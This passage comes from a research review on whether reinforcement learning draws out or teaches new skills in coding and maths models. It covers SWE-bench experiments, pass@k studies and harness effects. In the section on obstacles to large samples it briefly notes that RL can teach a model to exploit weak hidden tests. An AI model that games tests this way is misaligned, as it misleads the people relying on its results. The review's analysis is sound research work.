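The step from 20.5% to 39.0% doesn't isolate the advantage of RL over fine-tuning on successes, because RL also used far more attempts. It ran for over 100 rounds of at least 1,000 attempts each, while the fine-tuning used one batch of successes from the untrained model. Repeating the fine-tuning with fresh successes each round would have been a fairer comparison.

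The first step looks like elicitation, because the model learned only from its own earlier attempts and mainly corrected formatting errors. RL is harder to classify. The untrained model could already solve 31.0% of the Verified tasks when given ten attempts at each, so RL partly made occasional successes reliable.

### How much of the gain is format

*SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, February 2025) allows a rough estimate of how much format matters. It was the first large-scale use of RL on real software issues. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was trained to write a patch in one reply, with no agent loop and no tests. A badly formatted reply scored −1. Any other reply scored between 0 and 1 depending on how closely its text matched the gold patch.

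The resulting model is known for resolving 41.0% of Verified by writing 500 patches per task and using tests to choose one. A simpler experiment is more informative here, in which Wei and colleagues gave each version of the model the files that needed editing and let it write a single patch. They also tried SFT on examples that Llama itself had helped to write, and RL with a stricter reward that gave 1 only for an exact copy of the gold patch. The last column below divides the number of correct repairs by the number of well-formed replies.

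| Version of the model | Well-formed replies | Correct repairs | Correct share of well-formed replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.2% | 5.4% | 44% |
| SFT | 96.2% | 29.6% | 31% |
| RL, exact-match reward | 94.2% | 29.0% | 31% |
| RL, similarity reward | 95.6% | 34.8% | 36% |

The untrained model was right in 44% of the cases where it produced a usable reply, so it could fix bugs when it got the format right. Those cases were probably the easier tasks, so training didn't necessarily make its repairs worse.

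In the exact-match run, the average reward was still about zero at the end of training, so the model hardly ever reproduced a gold patch and had little to learn from except the penalty for bad format. Even so, its score rose from 5.4% to 29.0%, which suggests that learning the format accounts for about 24 of the 29 points that the best version gained. The rest of the gain appeared only with the similarity reward and probably reflects better repairs, though each version is a single training run.

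Answer format also affected an apparent gain in mathematics. After RL on software issues, the Llama model's score on a maths benchmark rose by 10.5 points under strict marking, but by only 2.8 points when the marker accepted a second answer format.

These results come from single replies, whereas an agent has to work over many turns. Still, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reports that RL on code repair in the Agentless workflow also improved results in agent harnesses, so practice at writing patches can carry over to agentic tasks.

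### Why pass/fail rewards teach little on hard tasks

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, because every advantage is then zero, and the same is true if they all succeed. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, give the probability of such a silent group. For a model that succeeds on a task with probability $q$ and makes $G$ attempts, it is

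$$P(\text{silent}) = q^G + (1-q)^G$$

At a 5% success rate, the probability that eight attempts all succeed or all fail is $0.05^8 + 0.95^8$, or 66%. The table also gives this probability for other success rates and for groups of 64 attempts, the size that Nemotron-Cascade 2 used for its agents.

| Success rate on the task | Silent groups, 8 attempts | Silent groups, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 96% | 73% |
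| 5% | 66% | 4% |
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | about 0% |

Larger groups help a lot at 5%, but they cost eight times as much and still leave most groups silent at 0.5%.

The formula applies to one task at a time, so a model's average score may not show how many groups are silent. A model that always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others also averages 5%, yet all its groups are silent. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *SWE-Master*. They ran strong models several times on four public task collections, and the models solved most tasks either every time or never.

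A failed project fits this account. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model with RL on about 280 SWE-bench tasks, using a pass/fail reward. The reward may not have been the only cause of the failure, since 280 tasks is also a very small training set.

In Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), how much RL improved the model depended on the choice of training tasks. The company and its partner Agentica trained Qwen3-32B with RL alone to produce an agent called DeepSWE-Preview, using a 0-or-1 reward and 4,500 tasks from the R2E-Gym collection. In 200 training steps, the model's score on Verified rose from 23% to 42%. It improved little when trained on two other collections, SWE-smith and SWE-Gym, where it often failed every attempt at a task. Together AI thinks R2E-Gym worked better because it had enough tasks of gradually increasing difficulty.

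Developers can also remove tasks that are too easy or too hard before RL begins, as *SWE-Universe* did after running its starting model on the training tasks. RL then raised a Qwen3-30B-A3B model from about 32% to a peak of 42.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual. The peak slightly overstates the improvement because it is partly due to luck. The paper also doesn't say exactly which version of the model RL started from. The public instruct version scores only 22.0% on SWE-bench Verified in one harness, so a starting score of 32% on the multilingual tasks suggests that the starting model had already had some agent training.

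Another solution is to train the model on examples (SFT) before RL, as Golubev and colleagues did. *ExecCritic* (2026) compares RL with and without SFT for a model that writes tests to expose the bug in an issue. SFT was necessary in these runs, because without it the reward stayed low and erratic. After SFT on 5,000 trajectories, the model wrote a valid test for 39.6% of the Verified issues, and RL raised this to 62.2%.

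A model that doesn't improve under RL might therefore do so with easier tasks, larger groups or a few thousand examples.

### Imitating a stronger model

The largest gains from post-training come from SFT on a stronger model's trajectories. Song, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on successful runs by GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2, which raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 6.2% to 57.8%. RL then raised it to 61.4%. They used about 60,000 training examples for the fine-tuning, which probably counts five passes over 12,567 selected trajectories.

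In *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) went further with SFT alone. They built OpenSWE, a collection of 45,320 tasks with working tests, and ran GLM-4.7 four times on each. They kept successful runs only from tasks that GLM-4.7 had solved once or twice, which left about 13,000 runs. Building the tasks and selecting the runs cost about $1.47 million. The models they fine-tuned had been pretrained but not instruction-tuned.

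| Starting model | Post-training | Runs from a stronger model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Own successes, then RL | No | 11.4% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | RL | No | 23% | 42.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | SFT | Yes | 6.2% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | SFT, then RL | Yes | 6.2% | 61.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Base | SFT | Yes | not reported | 62.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Base | SFT | Yes | not reported | 66.0% |

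The scores measured before training are unreliable. Golubev and colleagues list results for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct from several projects, and they range from 6.4% to 14.3%. Much of an apparently large gain may come from using a harness that suited the original model badly.

Distillation is a bigger problem for interpreting the "after" scores. A trajectory by GLM-4.7 shows how to search a project, what to suspect and when to run the tests. A model that imitates thousands of these trajectories may learn new skills that came from GLM-4.7's own training. The two 72B results are consistent with this. One model reached 39.0% by learning from its own attempts, and another from the same family reached 66.0% by learning from GLM-4.7's. But the starting versions, tasks and amounts of training also differed, so the gap between the scores doesn't isolate GLM-4.7's contribution.

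The quality of the runs seems to matter more than their number. In *daVinci-Dev*, the strong SFT baseline trained the same 72B base model on 18,500 runs from the older GLM-4.6 and reached 56.6%, so OpenSWE scored higher with fewer runs. The tasks also matter. When Fu and colleagues instead used GLM-4.7's runs on SWE-rebench tasks, the 32B model reached only 50.2%, while the 72B model reached 63.4%.

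The students may also be approaching their teacher's level. Song, Huang and colleagues measured the teacher, GLM-4.7, at 66.2% in their own harness, close to the 72B student's 66.0%, although GLM-4.7's developer reports 73.8%. A resolve rate after distillation depends on both models, so it can't show how much of the ability the student already had.

Some of the effect is probably elicitation, though. The 72B model's score on a set of maths problems rose from 60.4% to 72.6% after training on software trajectories, which are unlikely to teach mathematics. Its score on factual questions barely changed. The model may have learned from GLM-4.7 to work through a problem before answering, and then applied that to mathematics from its earlier training.

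RL added much less after distillation. It raised the score of Song, Huang and colleagues' model by only 3.6 points, compared with about 19 for both Golubev and colleagues' model and Together AI's. When Together AI tried RL on models that had first imitated Claude's runs, the models didn't improve in 100 rounds. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that RL adds less on word problems when a model has already learned more from earlier training.

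Even the 3.6-point gain may come partly from the model learning to submit its work in time. Early in RL, about 20% of the SWE-Master model's attempts ran out of time or turns without submitting anything, often because the model kept rewriting its own tests. In 24.3% of those attempts, the code was already fixed, so about 5% of all attempts were correct but unsubmitted repairs. The team began submitting such patches automatically, at half the usual reward. The model also ran more commands and made more edits after RL, so it may have become better at debugging too. *SWE-Master* refers to both eliciting and extending abilities, and its results are consistent with both.

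### RL on a model that was already strong

Most of these experiments start with models that were poor agents, but Mehta and colleagues at the data company Surge AI started with a good one, Kimi K2.7 Code. This open coding model from Moonshot AI has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time. The Surge AI team trained it with RL alone, in one pass through 1,700 tasks. 1,000 of the tasks required a change to a real project, and 700 required some other result in a command-line environment. Experts wrote the tasks and spelled out each requirement so that hidden checks could grade it separately.

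The team also kept the update small by training a rank-32 adapter. This leaves each original weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

$B$ has only 32 columns and $A$ has only 32 rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the adapter has about 262,000 adjustable numbers, or 1.6% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix.

To avoid silent groups, the reward gives partial credit. For an attempt that scores $F_1$ to $F_n$ on the $n$ checks of the requested behaviour, it works out as

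$$R = \begin{cases} \dfrac{F_1 + \cdots + F_n}{n} & \text{if every pass-to-pass test still passes} \\ 0 & \text{if any of them fails} \end{cases}$$

An attempt that satisfies 3 of 12 checks earns 0.25. One that satisfies all 12 but breaks one existing test earns nothing, so the model can't gain by breaking old features to add new ones. Failed attempts that satisfy 9 and 11 checks now earn different rewards, and the model can learn from the difference.

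Mehta and colleagues then tested the model on six outside benchmarks. Terminal-Bench covers hard command-line tasks, and SWE-Marathon consists of building complete systems, which can take an agent hours. The DeepSWE benchmark is unrelated to the DeepSWE-Preview agent.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After | 95% interval for the gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | −0.2 to 9.7 |
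| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | −3.2 to 42.3 |

Three of the six intervals contain zero, including the one for SWE-Bench Pro. The pooled gain of 7.0 points, with an interval from 3.0 to 11.0, is much stronger evidence. It counts Terminal-Bench 4 but not version 3, which overlaps with it. The intervals are probably too wide, because they were calculated as if the two models had attempted different tasks.

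The "before" scores for DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1 come from public leaderboards. In Surge's own run, the untrained model scored 26.5% on DeepSWE, which would make that gain 16.9 points. The 4.5-point gap between two runs of the same model also gives an idea of how noisy a 113-task benchmark is.

Surge AI sells tasks like these, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The study also included no comparison training run that used cheaper tasks or a pass/fail reward. It gives good evidence that this training improved the model, but not that the improvement required expert-written tasks or partial credit.

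### Nearly finished work

Most of the untrained model's 83 failed runs on DeepSWE came close to passing, though each scored zero. The median failed run passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature, and 84% of the failed runs broke nothing that had worked before.

One task listed 20 requirements for a feature in FastAPI, a Python framework for web services. The untrained model built nearly all of it but wrote two top-level functions where the specification required methods of an object. It passed 121 of 137 tests. The trained model wrote both as methods and passed all 137.

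Other failures came from weak checking. One task required default values to work in both named and anonymous functions. The untrained model supported only anonymous functions and tested only those, so its tests didn't reveal the omission. The trained model began with the named example in the specification. In another task, the untrained model had to stop page elements from shifting as a website loaded, and it did so partly by deleting two components it was supposed to keep.

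After RL, the model's median run on DeepSWE also fell from 150 steps to 98, so RL doesn't always teach a model to persist longer. It did lengthen the runs of the weaker SWE-Master model.

Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model already had most of the domain knowledge and learned "a way of finishing work". The near-miss figures support this conclusion well because they cover every failed run. The individual cases are weaker evidence because the team looked for them only among tasks that the trained model alone had solved. They don't show how common each habit was, or whether the trained model picked up new faults on tasks it no longer solved.

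Missed requirements compound in the same way as errors at individual steps. On a task with 20 independent requirements, a model that meets each one 94% of the time completes 29% of attempts, and a model that meets each one 96% of the time completes 44%. Those figures happen to be close to the DeepSWE scores before and after RL.

### Elicitation or learning

The small scale of the Surge run seems to favour elicitation, since 1,700 tasks are probably too few to teach a model software engineering. The same company also reports that training another model on office work, with no software tasks, raised its SWE-Bench Pro score from 20.5% to 26.3%. That model can't have gained much knowledge of code from the training.

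But the training was larger than it may seem. With eight attempts per task, the model made over 13,000 attempts, many of them long. The small adapter is even weaker evidence that RL elicited a skill rather than taught one. Mehta and colleagues cite research from the company Thinking Machines Lab in which low-rank adapters did as well as full training for RL, because each attempt provides little information. If so, an adapter would be enough in either case.

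The argument that the model learned new skills rests on its gains transferring to other benchmarks. Surge collected its tasks before four of the six benchmarks came out, two of the benchmarks used harnesses that the model had not been trained on in this run, and SWE-Marathon's tasks were far longer than any in the training set. The model is therefore very unlikely to have learned only the conventions of one benchmark. This doesn't rule out elicitation, because a habit of checking every requirement would help on new and longer tasks even if the model had always been capable of it.

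Prompting the model before RL could help show whether it learned the habit during RL or RL only elicited it. If telling the model to list every requirement, test each one and protect existing features produced most of the same gains, then RL mainly elicited the habit. If the instructions made little difference, the case for learning would be much stronger. Mehta and colleagues don't report such a test.

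Even a clear answer would be weak evidence about mid-training, because nobody outside Moonshot knows what Kimi K2.7 Code had already learned, or at which stage. Moonshot had trained its earlier Kimi K2 with large amounts of synthetic agent data and RL, so the Surge run may have drawn on knowledge from earlier post-training. The same uncertainty applies to Qwen3-32B. Together AI describes it as trained "from scratch" with RL, but Alibaba had already trained it to reason at length and follow instructions. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's trouble with commands suggests that it had little practice in that kind of harness, but Alibaba has also disclosed little about its instruction tuning.

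Each of these experiments has at least one of the two confounds. Golubev and colleagues avoided distillation but started from an instruct model. Fu and colleagues started from base models but trained them on GLM-4.7's runs. A cleaner experiment would take a model whose training data are all public and train it only on its own attempts. Such a model might succeed so rarely that in almost every group of attempts, all would fail and provide no training signal. The usual remedy is to train on worked examples from a better agent, but that would reintroduce distillation. Partial credit or easier tasks might avoid this problem, but the training run would be much longer.

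## Repeated-sampling studies of models before and after training

Researchers can also look for what RL adds by comparing existing versions of a model from before and after RL. They give both versions many attempts at each problem and plot pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, against k. The RL version usually leads at one attempt, so researchers check whether it still leads as k grows.

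Suppose a model solves problem A on 2% of attempts before RL and on 60% afterwards. Given 256 attempts, both versions will almost certainly solve it at least once, so RL only made an existing success more frequent. Now suppose RL raises the success rate on problem B from one in 100,000 attempts to one in 20. Given 256 attempts, the old version has a 0.3% chance of solving it and the new version is nearly certain to, so RL may have added something. If the old version solves more problems than the new one when both get many attempts, RL has made some problems harder to solve.

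When the curves meet, the ability was there before RL, but it could have come from pretraining, mid-training or fine-tuning. To find out which, researchers would have to run the same comparison before and after each of those stages.

### Maths and coding problems

Yue and colleagues ran the best-known study of this kind. On six maths benchmarks, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters before and after RL. They allowed 128 attempts per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on the small sets of competition problems. The RL versions scored higher with one attempt, but the versions without RL caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then passed them. On Minerva, which includes many physics questions, the 32B model without RL was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

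They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and followed its scores on 821 held-out problems from the Omni-MATH benchmark.

| RL steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After RL training, pass@1 nearly tripled, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell by about 5 points, or 43 problems. The choice of RL algorithm made little difference, with pass@256 ranging from 67.0% to 69.7% across six algorithms.

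For coding, Yue and colleagues used two models that others had trained with RL. Code-R1 started from an instruction-tuned 7B Qwen model, and DeepCoder-14B started from a model distilled from DeepSeek R1. The pattern was the same as in maths. On one stretch of about 50 problems from LiveCodeBench, the 7B model solved 23 before RL and 20 afterwards. It solved 19 problems both times, so after RL it solved one new problem and failed four that it had solved before.

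For these coding problems, the model must write a self-contained program in a single reply, with no repository to search and no way to run code. The result is evidence that RL added little to those two models, but it doesn't show whether their ability came from pretraining or from the instruction tuning and distillation.

### Lucky answers

Maths benchmarks usually check only the final answer, so a model given enough attempts can get it right by chance. Both sides of this debate use the AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone guessing at random would have about a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

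Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that starting models catch up over many attempts because they sometimes reach the right answer by luck. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RL. When only the answer had to be correct, the starting model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. But the RL version stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, up to 1,024 attempts, when the reasoning also had to be correct. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems came out after the starting model's training data ended.

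The gap was much smaller on two easier benchmarks, where the starting model soon found solutions with sound reasoning, and RL brought no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues relied on an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning. They had it check each solution several times and confirmed some of its judgments by hand, but it may still mark down terse solutions that skip steps, which would probably lower the starting model's scores more.

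Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read solutions to the hardest problems, which the models solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the 7B model without RL had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME 2024, it had one for five of the six problems they could judge. The RL version did no better, with 23 of 25 and four of six. The two teams studied models of different sizes, and a handful of AIME problems is too few to be conclusive. Luck seems to inflate the starting model's curve on problems with short answers, and it accounts for at least part of the convergence there.

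For code, where luck matters less, Wen and colleagues cite the AceReason-Nemotron paper, which reports that its RL model kept its lead on a later version of LiveCodeBench. The published results on coding problems are therefore mixed.

### Earlier and longer RL

Another reply is that RL looks unproductive because developers apply it so late. For *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them maths, and saved copies along the way. They applied RL to these copies either directly or after SFT on worked solutions.

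After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, direct RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to 18% and also substantially raised pass@32. In the usual sequence, SFT raised pass@32 and the RL that followed lowered it slightly. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the narrowing Yue's team saw comes from the SFT stage. They suggest that the model had already seen solutions to the same problems during SFT, so it had little left to discover during RL.

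That can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues applied RL directly to pretrained models in their maths experiments and still saw narrowing. The number of attempts may matter more. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, possibly before their curves would have crossed. For the earliest checkpoints, they also report only the successful runs, because RL sometimes failed to improve those checkpoints at all.

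From 10 billion tokens onwards, direct RL and SFT followed by RL reached about the same pass@32. RL appears to widen the model's range when applied directly and narrow it when applied after SFT, largely because SFT has already made most of the gain that direct RL would make. A repeated-sampling study of a released coding model could likewise find either widening or narrowing, depending on how much SFT came before its "before" measurement.

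Direct RL worked less well on harder competition problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly maths and reasoning text to pretraining made the gain from RL much larger, while using a model four times the size did not. The gain from RL therefore depended on the earlier training data, which is consistent with the view that models acquire the ability in mid-training.

The evidence on longer RL is mixed. According to Wen and colleagues, *ProRL* (2025) argued that most RL runs cover a single subject and stop before the model has really explored. It reported new reasoning patterns in its longer runs but acknowledged a loss at pass@k. In the Omni-MATH experiment, pass@256 fell steadily with more training steps. But that run used only 2,000 training problems in batches of 128, so by step 450 the model had been through the whole set about 29 times. Some of the decline may come from this repetition.

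### An agent that searches for answers

Yue and colleagues suggested that RL might do more for agents, which can act on what they find. Zhai and colleagues tested this by giving Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a search tool. They compared the starting model with two trained versions, one using RL on 200 questions and the other using SFT on worked examples for the same 200. Each model made 64 attempts at each test question, with up to five rounds of searching and reading per attempt.

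The test had 100 problems of each of three kinds. The first kind needed two searches that the agent could plan from the start. The second kind needed a search that depended on the result of the first, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. The third kind was maths problems without search, which served as a control because the training included no maths.

| Type of problem | Solved before RL | Solved after RL | Gained | Lost |
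|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, no search | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues see the last row as evidence that RL expanded what the agent could do. On these questions, the model scored slightly worse after RL at a single attempt (33.5%, against 36.3% before). The scores were equal at about four attempts, and the RL model was 4 points ahead at 64, so the curves moved apart as attempts increased, whereas Yue and colleagues' curves had met.

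Six problems changing hands is very little to go on. If RL had made no real difference, each change would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. For $g$ gains and a smaller number $l$ of losses, the probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction is

$$p = \frac{2}{2^{\,g+l}} \sum_{i=0}^{l} \binom{g+l}{i}$$

For a split of 5 against 1, the two-sided sign test gives a p-value of $2 \times (1+6)/64$, or about 0.22. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur more than one time in five. The 4 against 1 split in Yue and colleagues' coding list is weaker evidence, with a p-value of about 0.38.

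Six problems in the maths row also switched between solved and unsolved, which shows how easily this happens. If a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, it has a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Two sets of 64 attempts by the same model would therefore give different results for that problem half the time.

The comparison between RL and SFT is stronger. On the questions with dependent searches, RL solved nine that SFT did not, and SFT solved one that RL did not, which gives a $p$ of about 0.02. However, this is the most striking of several comparisons, and the calculation doesn't account for that or for chance variation between training runs. It also supports only the narrower claim that this RL run beat this SFT run. Part of the difference arose because SFT made the model worse. The SFT model solved only 73 of these questions, and its searches became repetitive,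 with about 15 different search sequences per question in 64 attempts, compared with 40 for the starting model.

Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models learned, because both trained on the same 200 questions. But the RL model made about 16,000 attempts at those questions, while the SFT model trained on one constructed example for each. SFT on a larger and more varied set might not have narrowed the model's searches so much.

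The results also don't support the claim that the benefit is specific to dependent searches, because RL gained five questions and lost one on the independent searches too. Pooling both kinds of search question gives 10 gains and 2 losses, with a $p$ of about 0.04. This is modest evidence that RL helped the agent answer search questions in general, and it is weaker than it looks because the questions were pooled after the results were known.

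Both versions of the agent gained almost nothing from more than two rounds, so RL did not teach it to search for longer. Zhai and colleagues describe the change as reweighting the model's existing strategies towards those that more often lead to a correct answer. Yue and colleagues would call that amplification, so the two teams disagree mainly about what counts as a new ability.

### Coding agents

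Cursor reports a similar result for software work in its *Composer 2 Technical Report*. The model's average score and its best-of-K score, which counts the best of K attempts at each task, both rose throughout RL. The tasks included some drawn from Cursor engineers' own coding sessions. Cursor takes the rise in both scores as a sign that RL both made the model more reliable and widened the range of tasks it could solve.

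How much the result means depends on K, but neither the text nor the caption presenting it gives K or the number of tasks. If K was small, amplification alone would produce a rising best-of-K score. For example, if a model's success rate on a task rises from 5% to 20%, its chance of solving the task in eight attempts rises from 34% to 83%, even though it could solve the task before the increase. A rise at K = 256 would be much more informative.

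The result shows that RL on realistic coding tasks can make a model more reliable without narrowing the range of problems it can solve, at least up to whatever K Cursor used. One possible reason is that Cursor never trained on the same prompt twice, whereas the Omni-MATH run repeated its problems many times.

No published study seems to have compared a model's SWE-bench results before and after RL using hundreds of attempts per task. The closest is by Golubev and colleagues, who report pass@10 on SWE-bench Verified for each stage of training Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

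| Stage of training | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.4% | 31.0% |
| After fine-tuning on its own successes | 20.5% | 43.0% |
| After the first stage of RL | 35.7% | 54.6% |
| After the second stage of RL | 39.0% | 58.4% |

Fine-tuning and two stages of RL together raise the score by about 27 points at both one attempt and ten, so extra attempts don't narrow the gap. But the second RL stage also allowed the agent twice as many turns. The fairest test of RL alone compares the model just before and just after the first RL stage, when the length limit was the same. In that comparison, the gain shrinks from 15.2 points at one attempt to 11.6 at ten.

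Ten attempts are too few to tell whether the curves would eventually meet. If a model fails a task ten times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%. With another 20 attempts, the starting model may solve many of the tasks that seem beyond it.

*Agent-RLVR* (Da, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two trained versions of the same Qwen model on SWE-bench Verified, with up to 32 attempts per task. One version had learned partly from attempts made with hints, and the other had not. The version trained with hints led by 2.6 points at one attempt and by 4.2 points at 32 (38.4% against 34.2%). This widening gap may not come from RL alone, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the hints after seeing the gold patches for the training tasks, so the model could have learned from Claude and from the human fixes. The paper also doesn't include a curve for the untrained model, so readers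 can't tell what training added overall.

The harness also affects these curves. After training, the Kimi-Dev model of Yang and colleagues solved 74.0% of Verified within ten attempts as an agent, but took 30 attempts to reach 73.8% in the Agentless workflow. We would therefore learn very little about training by comparing a "before" curve from one harness with an "after" curve from another.

### Obstacles to large samples on SWE-bench

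Cost is the most obvious reason nobody seems to have run the full comparison. Testing two versions of a model 256 times on each of the 500 Verified tasks takes 256,000 runs. At the 70 cents per issue that Agentless cost in 2024, that comes to about $180,000, and long agent runs can cost more. Each run also needs a working copy of the project and time to run its tests, which Da and colleagues list among the main difficulties of training agents this way.

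Stopping work on a task after its first success could save some money, but most of the expense comes from tasks the model never solves. Using fewer tasks is also cheaper, but it makes the score less precise. Golubev and colleagues tracked their training on a random 50 of the 500 tasks. With that many tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of 7 points.

Partial scores can also reduce the number of runs needed. A near miss in a single run, like those Mehta and colleagues found on the DeepSWE benchmark, suggests that the model may be close to succeeding, though it can't show how many more attempts the model would need.

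Format failures bias the comparison in favour of RL because they keep the untrained model's curve low regardless of its ability to fix the bug. In Golubev and colleagues' experiment, a fine-tuning step before RL, which mainly fixed such errors, raised pass@10 by 12 points. Someone who compared only the untrained and final models would attribute that rise to a wider range of skills. A fairer comparison would start from a model that has learned the command format and little else.

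Weak tests can have the opposite effect. When the hidden tests miss a fault, a wrong patch can pass, and over many attempts even a rare accident becomes likely. If a model that can't fix a bug produces such a patch once in 200 attempts, it has a 72% chance of "solving" the task within 256. The curves then meet at the top for reasons unrelated to ability. Tests whose results vary between runs have the same effect, which is one reason Golubev and colleagues ran the tests for their training tasks 50 times and discarded any task with inconsistent results. RL can also teach a model to exploit weak tests, in which case the gap would stay open for reasons that are also unrelated to ability.

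Qu recommends checking a random sample of the starting model's successes by hand and reporting how many are false. On SWE-bench this would mean reading patches, preferably from tasks the model solved only once or twice in hundreds of attempts, because those successes are the most likely to be accidental and also determine whether the curves meet.

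## Comparisons of released models and agent harnesses

Outsiders can't run training ablations on commercial models. They see only the finished model, its scores and whatever the developer publishes about its training. But they can test the same model with different set-ups, which shows how much of its score depends on the set-up.

### The same weights in different harnesses

Changing only the harness can move a score by ten points or more. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. On SWE-bench Verified, the harness accounted for differences of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 52.8% in mini-SWE-agent and 63.7% in Anthropic's harness, but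 cautions that reasoning settings and retry limits don't always match across such results. Some of these gaps may come from longer thinking or extra retries.

Two studies held more of the set-up constant. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran three models in seven general-purpose harnesses on 350 tasks, mostly from SWE-bench Multilingual. Every harness got the same task prompt and time limit but kept its own tools and stopping rules. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks from a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro.

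| Model | Benchmark | Worst harness | Best harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-flash | Claw-SWE-Bench | 38.5% | 62.8% | 24.3 |
| GLM 5.1 | Claw-SWE-Bench | 62.9% | 73.1% | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claw-SWE-Bench | 71.5% | 81.7% | 10.2 |
| Inkling | Pro V2 | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 |
| Kimi K3 | Pro V2 | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Pro V2 | 95.6% | 96.6% | about 1 |

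GLM 5.1 scored 10 to 24 points higher than Qwen 3.6-flash when both used the same harness. But Qwen 3.6-flash in its best harness scored about the same as GLM 5.1 in its worst.

Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 already solve about 96% of the tasks, which leaves little room for improvement, so the small differences between their scores with different harnesses don't show that harnesses have stopped mattering. Dan and colleagues also found that the harness explained only 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, but the choice of model explained only 2.7%, because all three models solved most of the tasks.

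A developer's own harness isn't always the best one for its model. *SWE-Serve* (2026) tests agents on 53 tasks involving software that runs AI models for users. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 75.5% in mini-SWE-agent. They scored lower in their developers' harnesses, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 73.6% in Codex and Opus 5 at 69.8% in Claude Code. The larger gap is about three tasks per run, so it could easily be due to chance.

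How a model submitted its patches had the largest effect. When GLM 5.1 had to write out its patch as text, it resolved 19.3% of Zheng and colleagues' tasks, and 69% of its patches couldn't be applied to the code. When it edited the files directly and the evaluation program extracted the changes, the model resolved 71.2%. An evaluator who saw only the first result could easily conclude that the model was bad at repairing software.

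### Turn limits and repeated attempts

The number of turns and attempts an agent is allowed also changes its score. Song and colleagues tested their SWE-Master models with limits from 25 to 150 turns. Scores rose substantially with the limit and levelled off after about 125 turns. The version trained with RL gained more from the extra turns than the version trained with SFT alone, so the measured benefit of RL depends partly on the limit an evaluator chooses.

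With 150 turns, the RL version of SWE-Master scored 61.4% on SWE-bench Verified in one attempt. At least one of eight attempts succeeded on 76.2% of the tasks. The score was 70.8% when a second model, which had learned to predict test results without running the tests, chose which of the eight patches to submit. Some of this 9.4-point gain over a single attempt therefore comes from the second model's training rather than SWE-Master's.

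Developers' own results also vary with the setup used to run the model. In 2025 Moonshot AI reported that Kimi K2 scored 51.8% on SWE-bench Verified in an Agentless workflow, 65.8% as an agent with one attempt, and 71.6% with several attempts. Alibaba reported 67.0% for Qwen3-Coder with a limit of 100 turns and 69.6% with a limit of 500.

### A harness the model extends itself

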